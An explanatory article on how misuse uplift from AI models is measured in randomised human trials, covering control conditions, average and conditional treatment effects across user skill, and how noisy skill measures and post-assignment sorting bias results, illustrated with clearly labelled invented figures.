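# How AI misuse uplift varies with the user: conditional treatment effects across skill

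## What is misuse uplift, and how is it measured as a causal effect?

Misuse uplift is how much more successful a person would be at a harmful task with access to an AI model than the same person would be without it. People who test large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use the term when they assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many leading developers have promised to run such tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes the tests as a key component of the companies' own safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

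Most published tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that the model answers alone. They don't measure how much the model helps a person. That person may not know what to ask, or the hard part may be manual skill rather than knowledge. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, stress the wide gap between describing dangerous work and carrying it out, especially for someone without training. To measure uplift, researchers have to recruit people, give the model to only some of them, and compare how many in each group succeed. This is usually called a human uplift study.

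The word "uplift" also has wider uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for trials of AI on people, separates a safety sense, where the worry is that added capability creates or amplifies risk, from a general-performance sense, which covers any gain in human output from AI. The paper also notes that OpenAI uses the word for differences between versions of a model, without human participants, and that machine-learning researchers use it for a technique that identifies the people most likely to respond to a treatment. All these uses suggest an increase, but access to a model can also have no effect on people's performance or slow them down, so misuse uplift here can be positive, zero or negative.

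### Compared with what?

An uplift figure means little without a stated point of comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, defines such a study by how far access to a model shifts performance "relative to a counterfactual", the situation in which the person lacks the model. In a trial, a control group works without the model, and the control condition is what the researchers allow that group to use.

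Suppose 30% of beginners succeed at a task with a new model and internet search. The invented figures below all use that 30% and differ only in the control condition.

| What the control group may use | Control group's success | Success with the new model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet search without AI | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| Internet search and an older AI model | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
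| Internet search and a human expert on call | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

All three rows are valid comparisons. The first shows how much AI adds to the web. The second is more useful to a company deciding whether to release the new model when the older one is already free, and the third helps show whether the model can stand in for a knowledgeable accomplice. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described the same range of comparisons in real studies, from basic internet search to access to human experts. One of them noted that programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, so the measured effect of a coding assistant is "always relative to something".

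Keeping the control group from using AI is a separate difficulty. A patient in the control arm of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but a participant told to use only the internet can open a chatbot in another tab. If a third of the control group in the first row did so, and did as well as the treatment group, the control group's success rate would rise from 15% to 20% and the measured uplift would fall from 15 points to 10. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and letting participants admit to cheating after the study without penalty.

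The control condition also changes over the years. If each new model beats the previous one by 10 points, and each study uses the previous model as its control, three successive studies will each report a gain of 10 points even though the total gain is 30. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Studies can guard against it by including a fixed control, such as internet search without AI, alongside the current one, though this becomes harder as AI spreads into ordinary tools.

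### Two results for one person

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman described in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin extended from the 1970s. Each person has two potential outcomes on a task, Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the model on that person is Y(1) minus Y(0).

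Here are four hypothetical people, the task they might attempt, and each person's result with and without AI. No real observer could see both results for the same person.

| Person | With the model, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |

The effect is zero for Ann, who succeeds with or without the model, and for Bill, who fails either way. Carla and Dan succeed only with the model. The bottom-right figure is the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0) over a stated population. Here it is 0.50, or 50 percentage points.

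In a yes-or-no task, the one remaining type of person is someone who succeeds only without the treatment, as *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017) explains. With a chatbot, this could be a person who would have found a sound guide online but instead follows a confident wrong answer. If such a person replaced Dan, the ATE would drop to zero, even though the model would change the result for two of the four people.

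Carla either has the model when she attempts the task or does not, so only one of her two possible results can ever be observed. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Testing Carla twice, first without the model and then with it, does not solve the problem. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains why with the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin. The person before the aspirin and the person after it count as two different units, each with one result missing, and the headache might have gone away by itself. Similarly, Carla has already had practice by her second attempt, and if she succeeds, the practice may be the reason. The before-and-after comparison works only if her result without the model would have stayed the same, and no data can confirm that.

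### What random assignment recovers

Researchers can estimate the average effect even though they can't measure the individual effects. Suppose they randomly give the model to two of the four people, who form the treatment arm, and use the other two as the control arm. There are six possible assignments, and each gives a different pair of success rates to subtract.

| Who gets the model | Success in the treatment arm | Success in the control arm | Difference |
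| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann and Bill | 50% | 0% | +50 points |
| Ann and Carla | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Ann and Dan | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Bill and Carla | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Bill and Dan | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Carla and Dan | 100% | 50% | +50 points |

The six differences average exactly 50 points, the true ATE, because each person is equally likely to land in either arm, whatever their two potential results are. On average, the control arm therefore shows how the treatment arm would have done without the model. A single random assignment can still give an estimate far from the true ATE, and with four people it usually does.

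Without random assignment, the comparison can get the sign of the effect wrong. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment has a true average effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only those who will not be worse off. The treated patients then do better than the untreated by 2.17, although the treatment is harmful on average. When a "clueless doctor" assigns treatment by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. The perfect doctor's comparison misleads because the patients who gain from the treatment in this simulation would also have done well without it. Comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who choose not to carries the same risk, since those who choose it may be more able or more determined.

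The calculation relies on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy in trials of AI. The first is that no participant's result depends on which arm anyone else is in. This fails if a participant tells a friend in the control arm what she learned from the model. The second is that "with the model" refers to a single, fixed treatment. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. If a model changes during a three-month trial, the trial estimates the effect of a mixture of versions.

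Random assignment also determines only who has access to the model, and some people in the treatment arm will barely use it. Comparing the arms as assigned, with those people included, gives the effect of offering access, called the intent-to-treat effect. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should report this separately from the effect among people who use the model when they have access. The difference matters for misuse because a determined attacker is likely to use the model.

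### How sure a trial can be

Suppose a trial of the comparison in the first row of the table of control conditions has 100 people in each arm, and 30 succeed with the model and 15 with internet search alone. The estimated ATE is 15 percentage points. Another 200 people from the same population would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies across such trials, and here it is 5.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 4 to 26 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

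Power is the probability that a trial of a given size detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually count an effect as detected when the 95% interval excludes zero. If the true success rates are 30% and 15%, a trial with 100 people per arm has a power of about 72%, so more than a quarter of such trials would miss a real doubling of the success rate. A stricter threshold lowers power. For new causal claims about AI, the 2026 guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Under that rule, the power of the same trial falls to about 40%, and the 15-point result above would not pass.

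Actual trials are sometimes far smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten volunteers, five in each arm. At that size, one person's result moves an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between arms can reach 32 points. The researchers say the study was too small for statistically significant results. They also argue that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis testing, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and should instead record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the model. Ten people can supply a useful record of this kind, but it would not show how large the uplift is. A larger trial could also measure the differences between people that the researchers cite as a reason to drop hypothesis testing.

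*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers reporting a result name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison each time, instead of using the word "uplift" alone. For the invented trial, the result would read: among adults with no laboratory training, access to model M raised the success rate on a harmless practice task by 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26) compared with internet search alone, over two weeks. The guidelines are new, and the paper acknowledges that they have not been tested by a systematic community review or a pilot. This recommendation hardly needs such testing, because the control condition alone can change the figure so much.

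### Why volunteers and harmless tasks

No ethics board would let a researcher ask people to attempt the harmful task itself, and in many cases the law would forbid it too. McCaslin and colleagues accept legal constraints and safety risks as reasons for a developer to report no human comparison, and give the example of tests that would require making prohibited substances. Researchers therefore use a safe substitute task that requires some of the same skills. The Los Alamos team, which used a routine biology exercise, lists safety first among its criteria for choosing a task. The task must involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake may create any. A human-subjects board reviewed that study beforehand, the volunteers gave written consent and completed safety training, and observers watched them work.

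A stand-in task also has to be hard enough to show the model's effect. If 90% of the control group can do it unaided, the trial can show an uplift of at most 10 percentage points, however much the model would help with a harder task. The Los Alamos paper judges its own exercise too easy in this sense, though staff had helped volunteers who were stuck. Each task also covers only one pathway, and as an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule it out on others.

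Researchers also cannot recruit the people they are worried about, so students, professionals and subject experts stand in for attackers. These volunteers differ from attackers in motive, patience and often training. The trial estimates the average treatment effect for the volunteers, which may not hold for the people a safety decision is about if the effect changes with a person's existing knowledge and skill.

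## What does an effect conditional on the user say that an average does not?

An average treatment effect describes the mix of people who happened to take part in a trial. To say how much a model helps a novice, researchers need the average effect among novices alone. Statisticians call such a quantity a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) and write it like this:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

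Here E[ ] stands for a mean, X is a characteristic of the person, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". If X is laboratory training, then τ(none) (τ is the Greek letter tau) is the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0) among people with no training. X can also combine several characteristics, such as laboratory training and experience with chatbots.

If the effect changes with the value of X, then X is a moderator, and its value has to be fixed before the trial begins. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, excludes from his definition any variable that the treatment itself affects, because sorting people by such a variable tends to bias the result. Suppose researchers sorted participants by a skills test at the end of a trial. Some people in the treatment arm would pass because the model had taught them, while those who passed in the control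 arm would have done so unaided, so the two groups would not be comparable.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate τ(x) as well as the ATE, because assignment is also random within a subgroup such as novices. Researchers subtract the control arm's success rate from the treatment arm's within the subgroup, which works as long as both arms contain some of its members.

### The same model in two trials

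Suppose a model changes success on a harmless stand-in task as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Effect, τ(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 2% | 8% | +6 points |
| Trained users | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Experts | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

Two teams run trials of this model. One advertises to the general public, and the other recruits through university biology departments.

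| | Novices | Trained users | Experts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Average uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public trial | 80% | 15% | 5% | 7.6% | 15.9% | +8.3 points |
| Campus trial | 20% | 40% | 40% | 32.4% | 45.6% | +13.2 points |

Each average is the sum of the group effects, each weighted by that group's share of participants. For the public trial this is 0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.3, and for the campus trial it is 0.20 × 6 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.40 × 10 = 13.2. If p(x) is the share of participants with characteristic x, the ATE is the sum of p(x) × τ(x) over all groups.

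The model and the three effects are the same in both trials. Larger trials would not close the gap between the two averages, because each is correct for the people in that trial. With these three effects, the average could fall anywhere between 6 and 20 points depending only on who is recruited. A developer that had promised to withhold any model with an uplift above 10 points would release this one after the public trial but withhold it after the campus trial.

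Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose next year's model helps every group more than the older one does, with effects of 8 points for novices, 25 for trained users and 13 for experts. If the team testing it recruits from the public, the average effect is 10.8 points. That is below the 13.2 points the campus trial found for the older model, so anyone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the new model helps people less.

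The average may also differ from the effect on every group. The average gain in the public trial was 8.3 points, but no group gained that amount, and the novices, who made up four-fifths of participants, gained 6. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues warn in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* that a medical trial's average benefit may not represent the effect on a typical patient in it. In the public trial, the trained users raise the average. If 1,000 people like its participants got the model, there would be 83 extra successes, 30 of them from the 150 trained users.

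An effect can even be positive for some people and negative for others. VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) describes a trial of two breast cancer therapies, only one of which included the drug tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels, a larger share were disease-free after three years on the therapy without tamoxifen. In all other groups, the therapy with tamoxifen did better. Similarly, a model could help novices while its errors mislead experts who would have managed alone, and a small positive average would hide both effects.

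The average of 8.3 is still the right figure for predicting the number of extra successes in a population with the same mix of users as the trial. For a different mix, an analyst needs the three group effects in order to reweight them. All these figures are differences in success rates. Measured as a ratio, the gain is largest for novices, whose success rate quadruples.

### What a group's effect leaves open about its members

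On a task that people either complete or don't, the model's effect on one person can only be +1, 0 or −1, so no trained user has an effect of 0.20. The 20 points are an average over trained users who gain from the model and trained users who don't, and very different groups can have that average. Here are two possible sets of 100 trained users.

| | The model harms nobody's chances | The model misleads some people |
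| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeed only with the model | 20 | 40 |
| Succeed only without it | 0 | 20 |
| Succeed either way | 20 | 0 |
| Fail either way | 60 | 40 |
| Total who succeed with the model | 40 | 40 |
| Total who succeed without it | 20 | 20 |

Both sets match the success rates of 20% and 40%. A trial of any size would give the same result for either, because each person is in only one arm. So the trial can show only that the model makes the difference for between 20% and 40% of trained users.

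The share of users who succeed only because of the model is most uncertain for experts. It is between 6% and 8% among novices, since so few would have succeeded without the model, but could be anywhere from 10% to 40% among experts. If it is 40%, the model also causes 30% of experts to fail where they would otherwise have succeeded. The CATE is then 10 percentage points, the same as if the model helped 10% of experts and misled none. But experts who were misled might learn to distrust the model, and the effect on experts would then grow over time.

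Researchers can divide people more finely. Suppose half of the trained users in a trial use chatbots every day and gain 32 points, while the other half rarely use them and gain 8. The trained users' average is still 20, but the researchers now know more about whom the model helps. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (Yang, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes the CATE as an approximation to the individual's effect, given what researchers have observed about the person. Observing more about the person makes the approximation closer but never gives the individual's effect itself. Each division also leaves fewer people in each group.

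Recruitment therefore affects group effects too. If three-quarters of the trained users in the next trial use chatbots every day, the effect for trained users will be 26 points instead of 20, even though the model and everyone's laboratory training are the same. Reporting τ(x) for three skill groups removes the dependence on how many people of each skill level took part, but not on how the people at each level differ in other ways.

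### Is it the skill that makes the difference?

In the example, trained users gain 14 points more from the model than novices do. Statisticians call this difference between two groups' effects an interaction. The trial doesn't show that training makes the model more useful, or that a novice who took a course would gain about 20 points from the model, because the researchers assigned the model at random but didn't assign the training.

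VanderWeele illustrates the problem with a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. If a person's genotype affects both their hair colour and how well the drug works, the drug's effect will differ between people with different hair colours, and a well-run trial will correctly find that difference. But as VanderWeele and Knol point out, dyeing someone's hair would not change what the drug does for them, because hair colour predicts the effect without causing it.

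VanderWeele separates two ideas that researchers often give the same name. In *effect modification*, the effect of one treatment differs between groups of people as they are. This is what a difference in τ(x) shows. In *causal interaction*, the effect of the treatment would differ if researchers also changed the second characteristic. To write this down, let Y(a, s) be a person's result when researchers set both access to the model, a, and skill, s. There is causal interaction between access and skill if

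E[Y(1, high) − Y(0, high)] ≠ E[Y(1, low) − Y(0, low)]

Here everyone in the population gets high skill on the left and low skill on the right. But in τ(x), the high-skill and low-skill groups contain different people, who may also differ in equipment, patience and whether they have colleagues to ask. Any of these differences could change how much a model helps.

VanderWeele and Knol give an example closer to the problem of skill. A trial randomly assigns homeless adults to a housing programme meant to reduce hospital stays, and the programme works better for those with part-time jobs. An administrator with few places can use this result to offer them to people with jobs. But the result does not show that finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them. Having a job may only be a sign of better mental health, which may be why the programme works better.

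Conversely, a real causal interaction can produce no difference in effect between groups. In VanderWeele's numerical example, a weight-loss drug for children works better with exercise. If researchers made every child exercise, the drug would take off 12 units of weight, and if they let none exercise, it would take off 7. But the children who exercise in this example also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug. As a result, the drug takes off 10 units both among children who exercise and among those who don't. He adds that an exact cancellation like this is unlikely in practice, though a partial one is entirely possible. A trial that finds equal uplift for novices and trained users therefore doesn't prove that training makes no difference to uplift.

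Which of the two ideas matters depends on the question. A developer who wants to know which people gain most from a model, as they are now, needs only effect modification. If trained people tend to have better equipment, so do the trained people the developer is worried about, and adjusting for equipment would give the wrong answer. A scoping review, *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, makes the same argument about its own field. It found that 23 of 107 studies of effect modification described their approach only with words such as "interaction" or "stratification", which left their question unclear.

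Causal interaction matters when we want to predict how six months in a laboratory course would change the risk from a novice, or whether tighter control over such courses would reduce what people gain from the model. To find out, researchers could recruit only novices and randomly assign two things, the course and access to the model. Suppose they found the following success rates, which are again invented.

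| | Without the model | With the model | Effect of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No course | 2% | 8% | +6 points |
| Course | 12% | 24% | +12 points |

Here the course raises the model's effect by 6 points, less than half of the 14-point gap between novices and trained users in the original trial. The rest of the gap could come from other differences between trained users and novices, or from a short course providing less skill than years of practice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

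Without such an experiment, researchers can measure and adjust for everything they believe affects both a person's skill and their success. VanderWeele notes that each moderator is likely to need its own list of such factors, and that randomly assigning the main treatment does not control for them. The list for skill would be long, and I don't think researchers in any AI trial could claim to have completed it. Differences in uplift between skill groups are best read as effect modification unless the researchers assigned the skill.

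### What marketing calls uplift modelling

Marketers estimated τ(x), in what they call uplift modelling, long before anyone applied the word "uplift" to misuse. A shop that sends out discount vouchers loses money on customers who would have paid full price, so it wants to find the customers whose behaviour the voucher changes. It sends vouchers to customers at random, records who buys, and fits a model that predicts τ(x) from what it knows about each customer. It then sends the next vouchers to those with the highest predicted effects.

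They also have names for the four types of person in a yes-or-no task. "Persuadables" buy only with the voucher, "sure things" buy either way, "lost causes" never buy, and "sleeping dogs" buy only without it. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method*, simulated 1,000 ride-hailing customers, of whom 237 were persuadables, 183 sure things, 560 lost causes and 20 sleeping dogs. They could count the types only because they had simulated whether each customer would buy with and without the discount. A real trial with these customers would show purchase rates of about 42% with the discount and 20% without it, but not which type each customer was.

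Misuse studies estimate the same quantity as marketing studies, and they also need random assignment and participants who don't influence one another's results. Trial results may also generalise poorly. Han and colleagues worked on real discounts at the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, where trial data made up only about 0.65% of traffic, and they report that models trained on this data were significantly biased when applied to the wider customer base. Generalising from a misuse trial is harder still, because its volunteers are not a sample of attackers, whereas Didi's participants were at least its own customers.

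A marketer with 10,000 vouchers only needs to rank customers correctly, but a safety decision depends on how large the effect is. If the effects in the three-group example were 2 points for trained users, 1 for experts and 0.6 for novices, the groups would rank the same as before, but the risk would be a tenth as large.

This difference also matters when choosing a method of estimating uplift. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) compared 12 such methods and the scores people use to choose between them. The most common scores depend only on the order in which a method ranks people, and ignore the size of the predicted effects. On data from a job-training experiment, choosing a method by these scores did no better than choosing at random when the decision was to treat everyone whose predicted effect was above zero. The problem disappeared when the decision was to treat a fixed share of people. This is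 a case study of a single dataset split ten ways, but the reason behind the result is general, since a ranking doesn't show whether an effect is above a threshold. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found, using partly simulated data based on 64,000 real customers, that methods that were good at choosing whom to target were not always good at predicting the size of the effect.

The "uplift curve" in marketing also differs from a graph of uplift against skill. Marketers rank customers by predicted effect and plot the total gain as they treat more of them, in order to test the ranking. The horizontal axis shows how many customers are treated, not how skilled they are.

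Finally, the marketer decides who gets the voucher. A developer who releases a model to everyone doesn't choose who gets it, so the people with the most to gain can start using it themselves. A developer who vets customers does choose, but with the opposite aim of keeping a dangerous capability from the people whose success at causing harm it would raise the most.

### A property of a user and a model together

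Uplift depends on both the model and the user, unlike a benchmark score, which describes only the model. It also depends on the task, the comparison and the time allowed, but even with those fixed, the same model in the three-group example gives 6 points of uplift to one kind of user and 20 to another. The model therefore has no single uplift value until the kind of user is specified.

Suppose both trials test the model from the example, M, and a second model, N, which explains the basics more patiently but has less knowledge of advanced problems.

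| | Novices | Trained users | Experts | Average in the public trial | Average in the campus trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model M | +6 | +20 | +10 | +8.3 | +13.2 |
| Model N | +12 | +14 | +2 | +11.8 | +8.8 |

N has the higher uplift in the public trial and M has the higher uplift in the campus trial. Each team compared both models on the same people, so the reversal comes from M and N helping different users rather than from a careless comparison between studies.

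For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name subgroups before the trial, including those defined by baseline skill and by familiarity with AI, and keep these planned comparisons separate from exploratory ones. A developer who had only the public trial's averages might restrict N and release M, even though M helps trained users and experts more than N does.

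## How is a user's skill measured before the trial, and what can go wrong?

Researchers must classify participants by skill before they can report uplift separately for novices and specialists. "Skill" covers several characteristics that might change how much a person gains from a model, and people can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a retired biology teacher may know the theory well but have done no laboratory work for twenty years.

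A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest is noise, such as lucky guesses or the effects of a bad night's sleep. Researchers can estimate reliability by testing the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.6 suggests that noise accounts for 40% of the variance. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a written quiz on laboratory methods can give consistent scores without showing whether people can carry the methods out.

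### Five characteristics

A written test measures subject knowledge most directly. Its reliability depends mostly on its length, because guesses average out over forty questions but not over five. Asking people to rate their own knowledge is quicker, but beginners may overestimate it because they don't know how much there is to learn.

Most researchers measure hands-on experience with a questionnaire. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The researchers asked participants about their experience of five techniques and added up the answers. Such answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as experience. Watching someone do a practical task, such as measuring out small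 volumes of dye, avoids both problems but needs a laboratory and staff. A single pass-or-fail attempt is a noisy measure of skill, so several scored attempts are better.

General reasoning is easier to measure well, because standard tests exist and their publishers have tried them on large samples. Hong and colleagues used a short form of Raven's matrices, in which people pick the piece that completes a visual pattern. Because the test doesn't measure knowledge of biology, it is useful for studying whether quick learners gain more from a model than slow ones.

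Education is the characteristic people are least likely to misreport, and researchers can check it against a certificate. But it is a crude measure of what someone can do. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biology-related fields, yet the trial admitted only people with no more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques.

Prior use of AI matters because the model helps only those who can get useful answers from it. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with these tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about them. Researchers usually ask how often people use chatbots, which measures habit better than ability. A short exercise in getting a correct answer from a chatbot on an unrelated subject would measure ability more directly. Some trials train everyone first; Hong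 and colleagues gave participants a four-hour course before assignment. Training narrows the differences between participants, and the trial then estimates uplift for people who have had the course.

### Why the value has to be fixed before assignment

Sorting participants by anything the model can change causes the same bias as sorting them by a skills test at the end of the trial. Researchers may be tempted to sort by chat volume, for example. Suppose a model has no effect on anyone. Each arm of the trial has 50 persistent people, 40% of whom succeed, and 50 less persistent people, 10% of whom succeed. In the treatment arm, 40 of the persistent people and 10 of the others chat a lot with the model.

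| | People | Successes | Success rate | Difference from control arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control arm | 100 | 25 | 25% | |
| Treatment arm, everyone | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0 |
| Treatment arm, heavy chatters | 50 | 17 | 34% | +9 points |
| Treatment arm, light chatters | 50 | 8 | 16% | −9 points |

The model neither helps heavy users nor hurts light users, but it appears to do both because persistent people chat more and would also have succeeded more often without the model. If the people who were struggling had chatted most, the model would have appeared to hurt heavy users and help light users.

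Comparing participants by chat volume can't settle whether more use brings more uplift. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, and they argue that this counts against a simple dose-response relationship. But the heavy users might have included both able people who knew what to ask and people who were stuck, and the higher success of the first group could offset the lower success of the second. The estimate was also imprecise, with the odds of success 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73).

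Comparing only the people who reach a certain task causes a similar problem. In this invented trial, the model gets more people through the first stage, including some who are weak at the second.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the second stage | 20 | 50 |
| Complete the second stage | 10 | 18 |
| Success rate among those who reach it | 50% | 36% |
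| Success rate among everyone assigned | 10% | 18% |

Suppose that 20 people in each arm would reach the second stage without help, and that the model raises their success rate there from 50% to 60%. They account for 12 of the 18 successes in the model arm. The other 6 come from the 30 people who reached that stage only because of the model. The model helps at every point, but a comparison of only those who reached the second stage would make it look harmful, because 36% of them succeed with the model and 50% without it.

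In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants chose which tasks to attempt, and one task was open only to people who had completed an earlier one. The researchers say both make the results for single tasks harder to interpret. Their main analysis avoids most of this problem by counting everyone assigned and treating those who dropped out as failures. A second analysis covers only the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The equal numbers don't guarantee that the same kinds of people stayed in both arms.

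Skill measures can also be distorted if they are taken after the trial begins. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, when the treatment arm had already been using the models. Those participants may have remembered their earlier experience differently after a week of learning what the work involved. The two arms gave similar answers on average, which is reassuring, but changes within an arm could still have cancelled out. Answers about how useful participants find AI models are a greater concern, because using the models is likely to change them. The trial's first task, a pipetting exercise, tested a basic skill, but participants did it after assignment, with whatever tools their arm allowed. The treatment arm passed it sooner, so it can't serve as a measure of prior skill.

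Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably have little effect on how well people complete visual patterns. But only 127 of the 153 participants took the test, so any analysis by reasoning score leaves out 26 people, and having the model may affect who drops out. A degree earned before the trial is safer to record late, because it can't change and researchers can look it up for people who have left.

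### Noisy measures flatten the gradient

In the earlier three-group example, the model's effect was 6 points for novices and 20 for trained users. Suppose a fifth of the people a questionnaire labels as novices are really trained users, and a fifth of those it labels as trained are really novices. The measured effects would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 points for "novices" and 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 6 = 17.2 for "trained users". The gap between the groups would shrink from 14 points to 8.4.

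The same thing happens when researchers measure skill on a scale. Suppose that uplift changes in a straight line with true skill S:

τ(s) = a + δs

Here δ is the change in uplift for each extra point of skill, which is the interaction term in a regression. Researchers don't see S. They see a test score X = S + e, where e is random noise that has nothing to do with the person's skill, arm or result. The reliability of the score is

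λ = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(e))

People with very high scores tend to be skilled, but they also tend to have been lucky, so their average true skill is closer to the overall mean than their score is. If skill and noise both follow bell curves and the mean skill is μ, the average true skill of people who score x is μ + λ(x − μ). Putting this into the equation for τ gives the uplift among people who score x:

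a + δ[μ + λ(x − μ)]

Average uplift plotted against measured skill is also a straight line, but its slope is λδ instead of δ, where δ is the slope for true skill and λ is the reliability of the skill measure. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. For example, if each extra point of true skill adds 0.5 points of uplift and the reliability is 0.6, the measured slope is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| Skill or score | Uplift for people with this true skill | Uplift for people with this test score |
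| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 15 | 13 |
| 70 | 20 | 16 |

When skill is measured noisily, the estimate of average uplift is still correct, but the estimate of how uplift varies with skill can be wrong. If only skilled users benefit from a model, it will seem to help weak users too, and its effect on the strongest users will look smaller than it is. A larger trial would estimate the wrong relationship more precisely. A finding that uplift doesn't vary with skill is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how reliable their measure of skill was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists noisy or low-reliability measures among the threats to a trial's statistical conclusions.

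The third column is useful to a company that uses the same test to decide which customers get access, because the company would want to know the uplift among people with a given score. Someone who wants to know what a real specialist would gain needs the second column.

One remedy is to test people more than once. If each test has reliability λ and the noise is independent between tests, the average of k tests has a reliability of kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ) (the Spearman-Brown formula). Averaging two tests with a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.75, and averaging four gives 0.86, which would raise the measured slope from 0.3 to 0.43. Another remedy is to divide the measured slope by the reliability, which here gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. This also widens the confidence interval, for example from (−0.1, 0.7) to about (−0.17, 1.17), so the correction gives a better estimate of the slope's size but no more evidence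 that uplift varies with skill.

The formula fails if the errors depend on skill, as they may in self-reports. Suppose beginners overstate their skill and experts understate it, so that a person with a true skill of 30 reports 40 and a person with 70 reports 60. The 20-point difference in uplift between them is then spread over 20 points of reported skill instead of 40, so the slope looks twice as steep as it is.

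### Sorting people by how they would have done alone

Researchers can combine the five characteristics into a prediction of how likely each person is to succeed without the model. They fit a regression in the control arm that predicts success from the characteristics, use it to give everyone in both arms a predicted success rate, and then compare the arms among people with low, middling and high predictions. Policy researchers use this method to find out whether a programme helps those most in need. However, *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that it can produce substantial bias when researchers fit the regression to the same control participants whose results they then use in the comparison.

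As an extreme example, suppose that a trial recruits two control participants and two treatment participants from each of 40 towns. Everyone has a 50% chance of success, regardless of town or access to the model. A researcher uses the results of each town's two control participants to predict how people from that town would do without the model. By chance, both control participants will fail in about 10 towns, both will succeed in about 10, and only one will succeed in the other 20.

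| Predicted success without the model | Towns | Control arm's success | Treatment arm's success | Apparent uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| 50% | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 100% | 50% | −50 points |

The sorting put unlucky control participants in the first row and lucky ones in the last, but luck did not affect where treated participants were placed. This difference makes the model seem to help the weakest users and harm the strongest. Sorting control participants directly by their own results would have the same fault, because those who failed have a success rate of zero by definition.

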